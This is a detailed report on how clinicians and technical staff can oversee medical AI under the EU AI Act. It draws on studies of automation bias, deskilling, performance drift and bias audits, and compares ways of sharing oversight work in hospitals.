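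Overriding an output takes mostly medical skill, and it helps only if the person judges the case better than the software does. Baydili and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, classified polyps correctly 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. The margin was small, so a beginner who overrode the software freely could easily make the results worse.

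Stopping a system takes both technical knowledge and knowledge of how the department runs. Most breast screening programmes outside the United States use two human readers per mammogram. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI cut total reading time by about a third. A service that had reduced its staff accordingly would have to find more readers before it could stop using the AI.

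### What one reader cannot see

Suppose one radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year with the help of AI, and 30 of the women have cancer. If the AI has a sensitivity of 90%, it misses an average of 3 cancers a year. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses an average of 6. A software update might cause such a drop, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a mammography study from January 2026, describes regular updates as normal for commercial systems.

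Even a radiologist who learned of every miss would have trouble recognising the fall. If sensitivity had stayed at 90%, the number of misses X would follow a binomial distribution with 30 cancers and a 10% chance of missing each one:

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(30, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(30−k), summed over k from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.07

So even with no fall, the radiologist would see 6 or more misses by chance in about 7% of years. In a group of twenty such radiologists, one or two would see this every year from software that was working normally. The radiologist could also overlook a real fall, because after a fall to 80% they would still see 5 or fewer misses in about 43% of years.

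Pooling the data solves most of the problem. The table adds a large screening service and a whole programme, each over one year. The standard deviation measures how much the number of misses typically varies by chance, and equals √(n × 0.1 × 0.9) for n cancers.

| | One reader | One large service | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Cancers | 30 | 120 | 600 |
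| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Expected misses at 80% sensitivity | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| Standard deviation at 90% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Size of the rise in standard deviations | 1.8 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

A rise of eight standard deviations is practically impossible by chance. Working alone, the radiologist would need twenty years to see 600 cancers. One large service could be fairly confident after a year, so system-level oversight doesn't always need national data, but somebody has to combine the readers' results.

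All this assumes that the misses are known, but many come to light only months or years later. The UK invites women to breast screening every three years. The original screening found 876 of the 2,001 cancers that Kelly and colleagues counted. Another 336 appeared between screenings and 789 at the next one, though not all of these later cancers would have been visible on the first mammogram. By the time a missed cancer was found, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have no record of what the software had shown.

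Because outcomes take so long to appear, people who monitor these systems often track a substitute measure. In late 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the software at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They watched its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests. They had set its threshold using data from about 2016. Within about two weeks, they saw recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Newer scanners were part of the cause, and raising the threshold brought the rates down.

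Recall rates can reveal a system that flags too much, but they are a poor way to detect the fall in the illustrative example. At a recall rate of 6.5%, the AI would flag about 325 of the radiologist's 5,000 mammograms, and missing three more cancers would reduce this to 322. Even across 100,000 mammograms, losing 60 of 6,500 flags would be within normal variation.

The Swiss data show a fault that a technical overseer could have found much sooner. With one threshold for all machines, the AI's sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and General Electric machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machines. It flagged about 23% of mammograms from the Siemens and General Electric machines and 5% from the Philips machines. Anyone comparing the logs by machine could have seen that gap before any diagnoses came in. But each site used only one machine at a time, so a radiologist at a Philips site had no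 other machine's results to compare.

Blum and colleagues simulated an AI that decided alone. On the Philips machines, it missed 12 cancers that radiologists had found, which is a good argument for keeping the case-level overseer too.

### What the figures cannot show

Pooled data don't help when an output is statistically ordinary but clearly wrong for the particular patient. In AESIA's insulin pump example, a wrong dose can come from a device fault that corrupts the blood readings, and a technician might well catch that. But suppose every part works and the system proposes eight units of insulin before dinner, as it does on most evenings, for a patient who has been vomiting tonight and will not eat. Eight units without a meal could cause dangerously low blood sugar, even though the readings, the dose and the logs all look normal.

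A clinician who had spoken to the patient would reject the dose at once. An engineer would have no reason to look at it, because one bad dose among ten thousand good ones would barely change the error rate. Mammography has less dramatic cases. The software in the Swiss study could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, so it might flag a scar that had looked the same for ten years. A radiologist with the old images would dismiss the finding.

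Clinical knowledge also matters once the statistics reveal a problem, because someone has to find the cause. Kelly and colleagues traced the shift in their London data to newer machines, a change in how the human readers behaved, and a different mix of patients. Kitamura and colleagues observe that developers can often identify a bias without help, but lack the detailed knowledge of patient care needed to find its source.

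### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowledge alone doesn't make an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it;
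- self-control: the person can decide on an available action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

They match the abilities to understand and interpret, (a) and (c), with epistemic access, and the abilities to override and stop, (d) and (e), with causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias involves both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in Article 14.

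A radiologist with one scan open normally has the causal power and epistemic access to deal with a wrong mark. Self-control is more fragile because exhaustion undermines it, and time pressure can keep the radiologist from understanding the case. Intentions can slip too, since a radiologist with forty scans waiting has a reason to accept the output and move on. Sterz and colleagues, like Baum and Laux, see a conflict between using a system and overseeing it. The radiologist also usually lacks epistemic access to the system as a whole, as the mammography example illustrates, and the power to change a threshold.

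An engineer, taken here to include medical physicists and data scientists, is in nearly the opposite position. Engineers may have good epistemic access to trends but none to the patient. They may know how to change the threshold but not have permission to, and they can't change a patient's treatment. They are interrupted less, but their task is duller. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person whose mind wanders while overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles because so little happens, and a monthly chart that rarely changes could have the same effect. An engineer who recommended buying the system might also be slow to report that it was failing.

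Sterz and colleagues would not call this engineer's monitoring "human oversight", because they treat performance monitoring as a separate task. Their use of the term is narrower than Article 14(4)(a), which includes monitoring the system's operation among the overseer's abilities. But they consider their four conditions broad enough to apply to other roles too.

This definition is awkward for hospitals because one person must meet all four conditions for a given risk. It isn't enough for different members of staff to meet them separately. In the lung example, the physicist had the knowledge and the head of radiology had the power, so neither was an effective overseer of that risk until they spoke by phone.

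### Is it enough to know how a system behaves?

One might object that overseers need no technical knowledge. Doctors prescribe drugs they couldn't make themselves, and perhaps a radiologist needs to know only what the software gets right and wrong. If so, one well-briefed clinician could do the whole job.

The Act's wording gives the objection some support. Article 14(4)(a) refers to "relevant capacities and limitations", which Sterz and colleagues take to mean that overseers need not understand every detail of the system. AESIA disagrees, stating that anyone who monitors a software system has to know how it is designed and built. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough remains a challenge.

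The objection seems right for single cases. A radiologist who knows that the lung software mistakes blood vessels for tumours can dismiss a mark on a vessel without knowing anything about neural networks.

Knowledge of a system's past behaviour is a good guide only while the scanner, the patients and the software stay much the same. An executive of the company behind the system in the Swiss study said that its training images came mostly from Siemens, General Electric and Hologic machines. Anyone who knew this had reason to distrust the system on a Philips machine before it missed any cancers. The study doesn't prove that the training data caused the poor results, but the distrust would have been justified. The overseer needed to know where the data came from, which is much less than a full understanding of the algorithm.

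Knowing how a system behaves may also not be enough to choose the remedy. In London, someone who knew only that the software recalled far too many women might have switched it off. Kelly and colleagues found that it still separated cancers from normal mammograms about as well as before, but that the threshold was in the wrong place. They expect that adjusting the threshold can correct for moderate drift, while a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining the model. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the software gets from an image to its output.

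The objection also does not imply that one person can oversee the system alone. Understanding how a system behaves requires knowing its performance rates, and a radiologist who sees 30 cancers a year cannot learn those from experience. The manufacturer can supply them in the instructions for use, but someone still has to check that they hold at this hospital this year.

### Why few people have both sets of skills

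Doctors and engineers learn their skills in different places. Kitamura and colleagues wrote separate lists of competences for users, purchasers, physicians who help to develop AI, and developers. They expect users to know that performance can suddenly worsen and to have a contact to alert, and they assign continuing monitoring to purchasers. Radiologists' training in AI is uneven. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review from November 2026, finds broad agreement on core topics but no consensus across training programmes. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (2025) notes that the UK has few radiologists with experience of AI who could teach others.

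Finding time for oversight is also difficult. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year reads about a hundred a week on top of other duties, and analysing logs is not part of a reading session. Shojaei and colleagues list the new work that AI creates for radiology departments, such as interpreting logs, documenting decisions and helping to detect incidents, and ask whether this work needs dedicated staff.

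Oversight also requires access to data. The logs that Shojaei and colleagues recommend would record the software version, scanner settings, confidence scores and overrides, and a clinician may never have seen such a file. Outcomes are often stored elsewhere. Blum and colleagues had to link their mammograms to a regional cancer registry to find the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Kelly and colleagues found that the screening services' records of these cancers could be incomplete, and used a national system to fill the gaps.

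Recent surveys suggest that most clinicians have only a general understanding of AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review from December 2025, found that physicians and trainees mostly had a moderate grasp of the concepts and a limited grasp of the technology. Only 10 of the 76 studies that assessed knowledge used questions with right and wrong answers, while the rest asked participants to rate their own knowledge.

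| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* | 1,125 gastroenterologists | 64% used AI in clinical practice, 38% had received training in it |
| *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (2026) | 587 Italian physicians | 18.4% had received training in digital or information technologies |
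| *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025) | 122 colorectal surgeons | 43.5% called themselves knowledgeable about AI, about 28% said they understood its methods |
| *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026) | 25 cancer doctors in Luxembourg | 22 had no formal training in AI, though all 25 had used a large language model |

*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review of Italian research, describes a survey of hospital physicians in northern Italy in which 15% rated their knowledge of AI as good and 30% as poor, yet 98% believed that AI would reduce medical errors. This combination of optimism and limited knowledge could make it harder for physicians who oversee AI to catch its errors.

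Self-ratings may partly measure confidence. In the Chinese survey, doctors with only a bachelor's degree rated themselves higher than those with a master's or doctorate, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, training and use of AI. These surveys also ask about AI in general. A surgeon who can't explain how an algorithm learns might still know which polyps the department's software tends to miss, which matters more for oversight. Training programmes seldom check for that knowledge either, since *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a review from September 2026, finds that objective tests of competence are uncommon.

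A few professions combine the two fields. Clinical informaticians are usually health professionals with further training in data and computer systems. Medical physicists know how scanners produce images and are used to testing equipment over time, though they don't normally diagnose patients. There is much less data on the supply of these specialists than on what doctors think they know. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a United Nations summary of a World Health Organization report on the 27 EU countries, reports that nearly half had created dedicated professional roles for AI and data science in health. Nearly three quarters were already using AI-assisted diagnostics, so at least seven were doing so without having created such roles. The report's data are from June 2024 to March 2025, and the summary counts countries rather than people, so a hospital can't tell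 from it whether there is anyone to hire.

Hiring such a person would help with knowledge, but much less with time and data. A radiologist who also has a degree in statistics and spends the week reading mammograms still sees only about 30 cancers a year.

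## How well do clinicians and technical staff catch the errors of medical AI?

An overseer with the right knowledge may still fail to use it. A radiologist who would find a tumour unaided can miss it because the software has marked nothing. Researchers study this by showing clinicians wrong outputs, either invented ones or real mistakes by a commercial system, and measuring how often they accept them.

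Such experiments test case-level oversight. Most evidence on system-level oversight comes from researchers who analysed data from systems already in use. It shows which faults people can find in data, but reveals much less about how often hospital staff find them.

### Early experiments with wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists wrongly believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced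 25% and the very experienced 46%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that nobody's health depended on these readings and that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the gap arose because the correct ones helped the radiologists.

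Showing clinicians why the software reached its answer may not help them catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to work out why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with image-based ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

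These figures give a rough idea of how often a model can go wrong before it does more harm than good. If a share p of the outputs is as bad as the biased model's and the rest are as good as the standard model's, the average effect on accuracy in percentage points is:

2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

This reaches zero when p is about 0.20. If the AI's output were bad in one case in twenty, clinicians would still gain about 2 points on average, though the patients in those cases would be much worse off. The calculation assumes that clinicians react to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is doubtful, since rare errors may leave them more trusting. But it explains how a hospital can have good overall results with AI while its staff are poor at catching the AI's mistakes.

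Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found a similar pattern among 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of findings on chest X-rays from 0 to 100. In about 176,000 readings, the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, and its help reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. The AI was more than 80 points out in only 371 readings, but in those the radiologists' error grew by 16.8 points. The overall effect also varied between radiologists, from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3.

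### Cancers that the software missed

In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published a more realistic experiment that used a commercial product and its real errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal cases it had wrongly flagged.

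For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They did better with AI on the normal cases it falsely flagged, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. In one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas but gave them low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious there without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

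So the readers were good at rejecting false alarms but poor at catching what the system failed to mark. A mark shows them where to check, but nothing directs them to a finding the system missed.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. In images of cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. These changes of about 5% seem too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and judged that they were not cancer, although an average over the whole image could hide a bigger change at the tumour.

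The experiment was a small pilot with far more errors than would occur in a screening service, and every reader worked without AI first. Chen and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on avoiding misses, since readers can dismiss false marks, but say this should not mean more marks on the screen. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on a case with four or more.

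### Does clinical experience protect?

Experience seems to help clinicians catch an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 scans for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. The table shows the results alongside those for mammography.

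| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Aneurysm experiment: scans with a false AI finding that readers rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
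| Aneurysm experiment: the same scans with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The very experienced aneurysm readers weren't swayed at all, but each percentage in the lower two rows is based on only 30 readings. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, covers a wider range of experience. It measures automation bias with an index, where a value above 1 means the AI was misleading people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least eleven years of clinical work.

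Yu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained from AI. However, they measured the net effect across all outputs, most of which were accurate. An experienced radiologist might resist more of the wrong outputs but learn less from the right ones, and so have the same net gain as a beginner. They also split the group at six years of experience, which is a low threshold for expertise.

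Experience protects less against misses. The ten mammography readers in the Nottingham experiment worked in the UK's national screening service, yet their sensitivity still fell by almost half when the AI flagged nothing.

Trainees may also follow a wrong AI estimate at a later step than researchers usually measure. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging rated mammograms and then decided how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. An assessor who checked only their ratings would have missed this.

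The type of task may matter too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with 223 dermatologists in 2025 who relied little on AI when classifying images. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, so the difference could come from their experience, the type of task, or both.

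Experts can also reject good advice from an AI. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did better overall with AI, and clear automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. But they were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent. It may have made the bias more severe, but the experiment had too few such cases to be sure.

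Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In the ear infection study, however, the most experienced doctors were the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. A hospital therefore can't assume anything about how readily its senior staff will accept an AI's corrections.

### Does training in AI protect?

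*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

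The advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

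These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the average by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. Physicians without the course might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows only that wrong advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation. Yu and colleagues' experiment also lacked an untrained group. All of their radiologists received an introduction to the AI and saw examples of its predictions, and large AI errors still misled them.

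*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which changed what physicians see on the screen. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in AI use diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. The traffic light was based on ratings by three language models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

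This result suggests that a better display can help people who have already had training. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. The errors had also been inserted deliberately, and other language models had a good chance of recognising them. When a model makes an error of its own on a hard case, the others may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green despite the error.

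Training also does little to reduce the effort of correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a radiologist can accept a mark with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software's design discourages the corrections that a course on automation bias is meant to teach.

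### Does routine use of AI weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians can catch the AI's errors only while they can still do the task without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether endoscopists at four Polish centres lost skill after the centres introduced AI for finding polyps in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

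The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer risk, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. With more patients, the doctors may have looked less carefully at each one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which would show how long the doctors spent looking, and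 that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the statistical adjustment didn't correct for.

Detection was also surprisingly low with AI. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because doctors' unaided skill had declined. Alternatively, the workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

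A longer study reached the opposite result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). They found no decline in adenoma detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who already detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial warns that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, which can't be right given who took part.

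The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill. Together, these studies indicate that a large, general loss of colonoscopy skill is unlikely, at least over a few years. They provide little evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the unaided skill.

### Good results in breast screening

Clinicians who are bad at catching AI errors can still perform very well with AI. The best evidence is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez reports the figures for all three stages.

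| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, so they include cancers that screening missed. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Reading work fell by 44%, which implies that most examinations were read by only one radiologist.

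The findings of MASAI and the Nottingham experiment are compatible, because most AI outputs in a screening programme are right, and the cancers that AI helps radiologists find can outnumber those it leads them to overlook. MASAI compared two whole ways of screening and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. It also tested only one AI system in one national programme, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment for harmless cancers.

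Good results are harder to find in less well-defined tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a circled area on a scan by looking at it.

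Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Human oversight may sometimes lower average accuracy on written cases, but a written case gives the model all the facts, which a real patient's record may not. Average accuracy also weights all errors equally, and an overseer who prevents a few fatal errors may be worth some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

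### Does a second person protect?

In the MASAI trial, AI replaced the second reading in most examinations without worse results for screening as a whole, which suggests that a second radiologist isn't always necessary. But how much a second person helps with the cancers that AI misses probably depends on whether that person has seen the AI's output.

As a rough illustration using the Nottingham figures, suppose a reader finds 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it, two readers miss cancers independently of each other, and a woman returns for tests if either reader is suspicious. Two readers who both see the AI's output would then find 63% of the cancers (1 − 0.61 × 0.61).

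| Who reads the mammogram | Share of AI-missed cancers found |
|---|---|
| One reader with AI | 39% |
| Two readers, both with AI | 63% |
| One reader without AI | 71% |
| One reader with AI and one without | 82% |
| Two readers, both without AI | 92% |

On these assumptions, two readers influenced by the AI do worse than one who hasn't seen its output. The real figures for pairs would be lower, because some cancers are hard for everyone to find. The table supports having one of the two readers work without the AI, but not switching the AI off, because the table leaves out the cancers that the AI helps readers find.

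*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. So a single clinician can provide some of the independence of a second reader by reading the case before seeing the AI's answer.

A second person can also mislead the first. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A junior may therefore find it harder to object to an AI's output once a senior colleague has said they accept it.

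These results are for a second clinician and don't show what happens when the second person is an engineer or a medical physicist, who would look at different information.

### Faults that appear only in the data

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 2021, researchers compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

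By these figures, about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have correctly flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised a false alarm in about 160 other stays. Ward staff must have noticed the false alarms. The misses were much harder to recognise as software errors, because a doctor who recognised sepsis without an alert was just making an ordinary diagnosis.

A data audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, found a fault that no single case could have revealed. A commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Finding the fault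 required asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a technician who checked only its accuracy would have passed it.

Neither fault was drift, since both models had their weaknesses from the start, or at least from their arrival at the hospital. The jump in recall rates that Kelly and colleagues saw in London is closer to drift. They noticed it in two weeks, but they were researchers looking for this kind of problem. A physicist with a monthly chart and many other duties might take longer.

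Some of a medical AI's errors depend on who operates the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people used ultrasound with AI on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and the operators' decisions about biopsies were no better after they saw its output. Since the patients were the same, the differences came from the scanning. Five patients are too few to tell a poor operator from an unlucky one, but a hospital that looked only at the overall accuracy would miss the differences between operators.

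These cases show that people can find such faults in data, but not how reliably they do so, because published audits are mostly those that found something. Testing physicists on simulated figures with a hidden fault would measure their reliability, much as Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists by giving them wrong suggestions.

None of these studies compares a clinician, an engineer and a mixed team on the same faults, and their results can't substitute for such a comparison. The 46% that very experienced radiologists scored on wrong suggestions and the finding that a sepsis model missed two thirds of cases reflect different abilities under different conditions. The argument for combining the two professions is based on what each can see, as in the calculation of how many misses a single radiologist would notice, rather than on a trial in which mixed teams did better.

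A hospital could collect some of the missing evidence itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining how often decisions changed from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Yu and colleagues propose testing how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether that radiologist should use it. Both methods need a clinician to judge the cases and someone with statistical skill to analyse the results.

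## How can oversight be divided between clinicians and technical staff?

A hospital that wants both professions involved has to decide how a concern gets from the person who notices a problem to the person who can act on it. No trial ranks the possible arrangements, but a hospital can compare them by following the same two faults through each one. For example, the lung software described earlier might be used in a department that reads 20,000 chest CTs a year. The first fault is that the software wrongly circles a blood vessel on a single scan one night. The second is that its false marks have doubled in the month since the hospital replaced a scanner.

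### Six arrangements

The letters in the table refer to the abilities in Article 14(4): (a) understand and monitor, (b) stay aware of automation bias, (c) interpret, (d) override and (e) stop. Matching them to the arrangements again requires interpretation.

| Arrangement | Abilities covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician alone | (b), (c), (d), and the understanding part of (a) | Training and reading time |
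| Clinician with technical support on call | The same, plus help with (a) and perhaps (e) | A rota of experts |
| Clinicians for cases, technical team for the system | All five, if someone has the power to stop the system | Analysts' time and links between databases |
| Multidisciplinary committee | (a) and (e), but slowly | Senior staff time |
| One dual-trained specialist | All five, while that person is at work | A scarce and probably expensive employee |
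| Monitoring by the vendor or an outside service | The monitoring part of (a) | A fee and a data protection contract |

A radiologist who oversees the system alone can easily dismiss an area it has circled by mistake, but if such mistakes double, nobody investigates the increase. A small practice with one device may still have no other option.

On-call technical support helps when the radiologist notices something odd. For example, the software might circle empty space beside the lung. The radiologist calls an engineer, who finds that the new scanner sends images in a different format and tells the department to ignore the software's marks on images from that scanner. Staffing a desk around the clock would take 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, though an engineer who covers several systems from home costs far less. On-call support doesn't help when the radiologist and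 the software both miss a tumour, because the radiologist has no reason to call.

When clinicians oversee cases and a technical team oversees the system, the team can detect the doubling of false marks on the new scanner and report it to someone who can suspend the software. Each radiologist records whether the marks on a scan were right. Every week, a physicist counts the false marks for each scanner and calls the head of radiology if the count passes an agreed limit. The head suspends the software on the new scanner while the physicist and a senior radiologist review the false marks together. At ten seconds a scan, recording would take the radiologists about 56 hours a year in total.

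This arrangement tends to fail when one group has to pass information to the other. Busy radiologists stop recording false marks, so the physicist's count falls and the software seems to have improved. In other cases, the physicist sends the warning to an inbox that nobody checks.

A committee of clinicians, engineers, lawyers and managers is good at decisions that need several points of view, such as whether to buy a system or which patients to exclude. It can't judge individual scans as they come in, and it may not deal with a fault until its next meeting. If a fault starts at a random time and is found at the next review, it goes undetected for half the interval between reviews on average.

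| Reviews | Average wait | Scans read in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | About 190 |
| Monthly | 15 days | About 830 |
| Quarterly | 46 days | About 2,500 |

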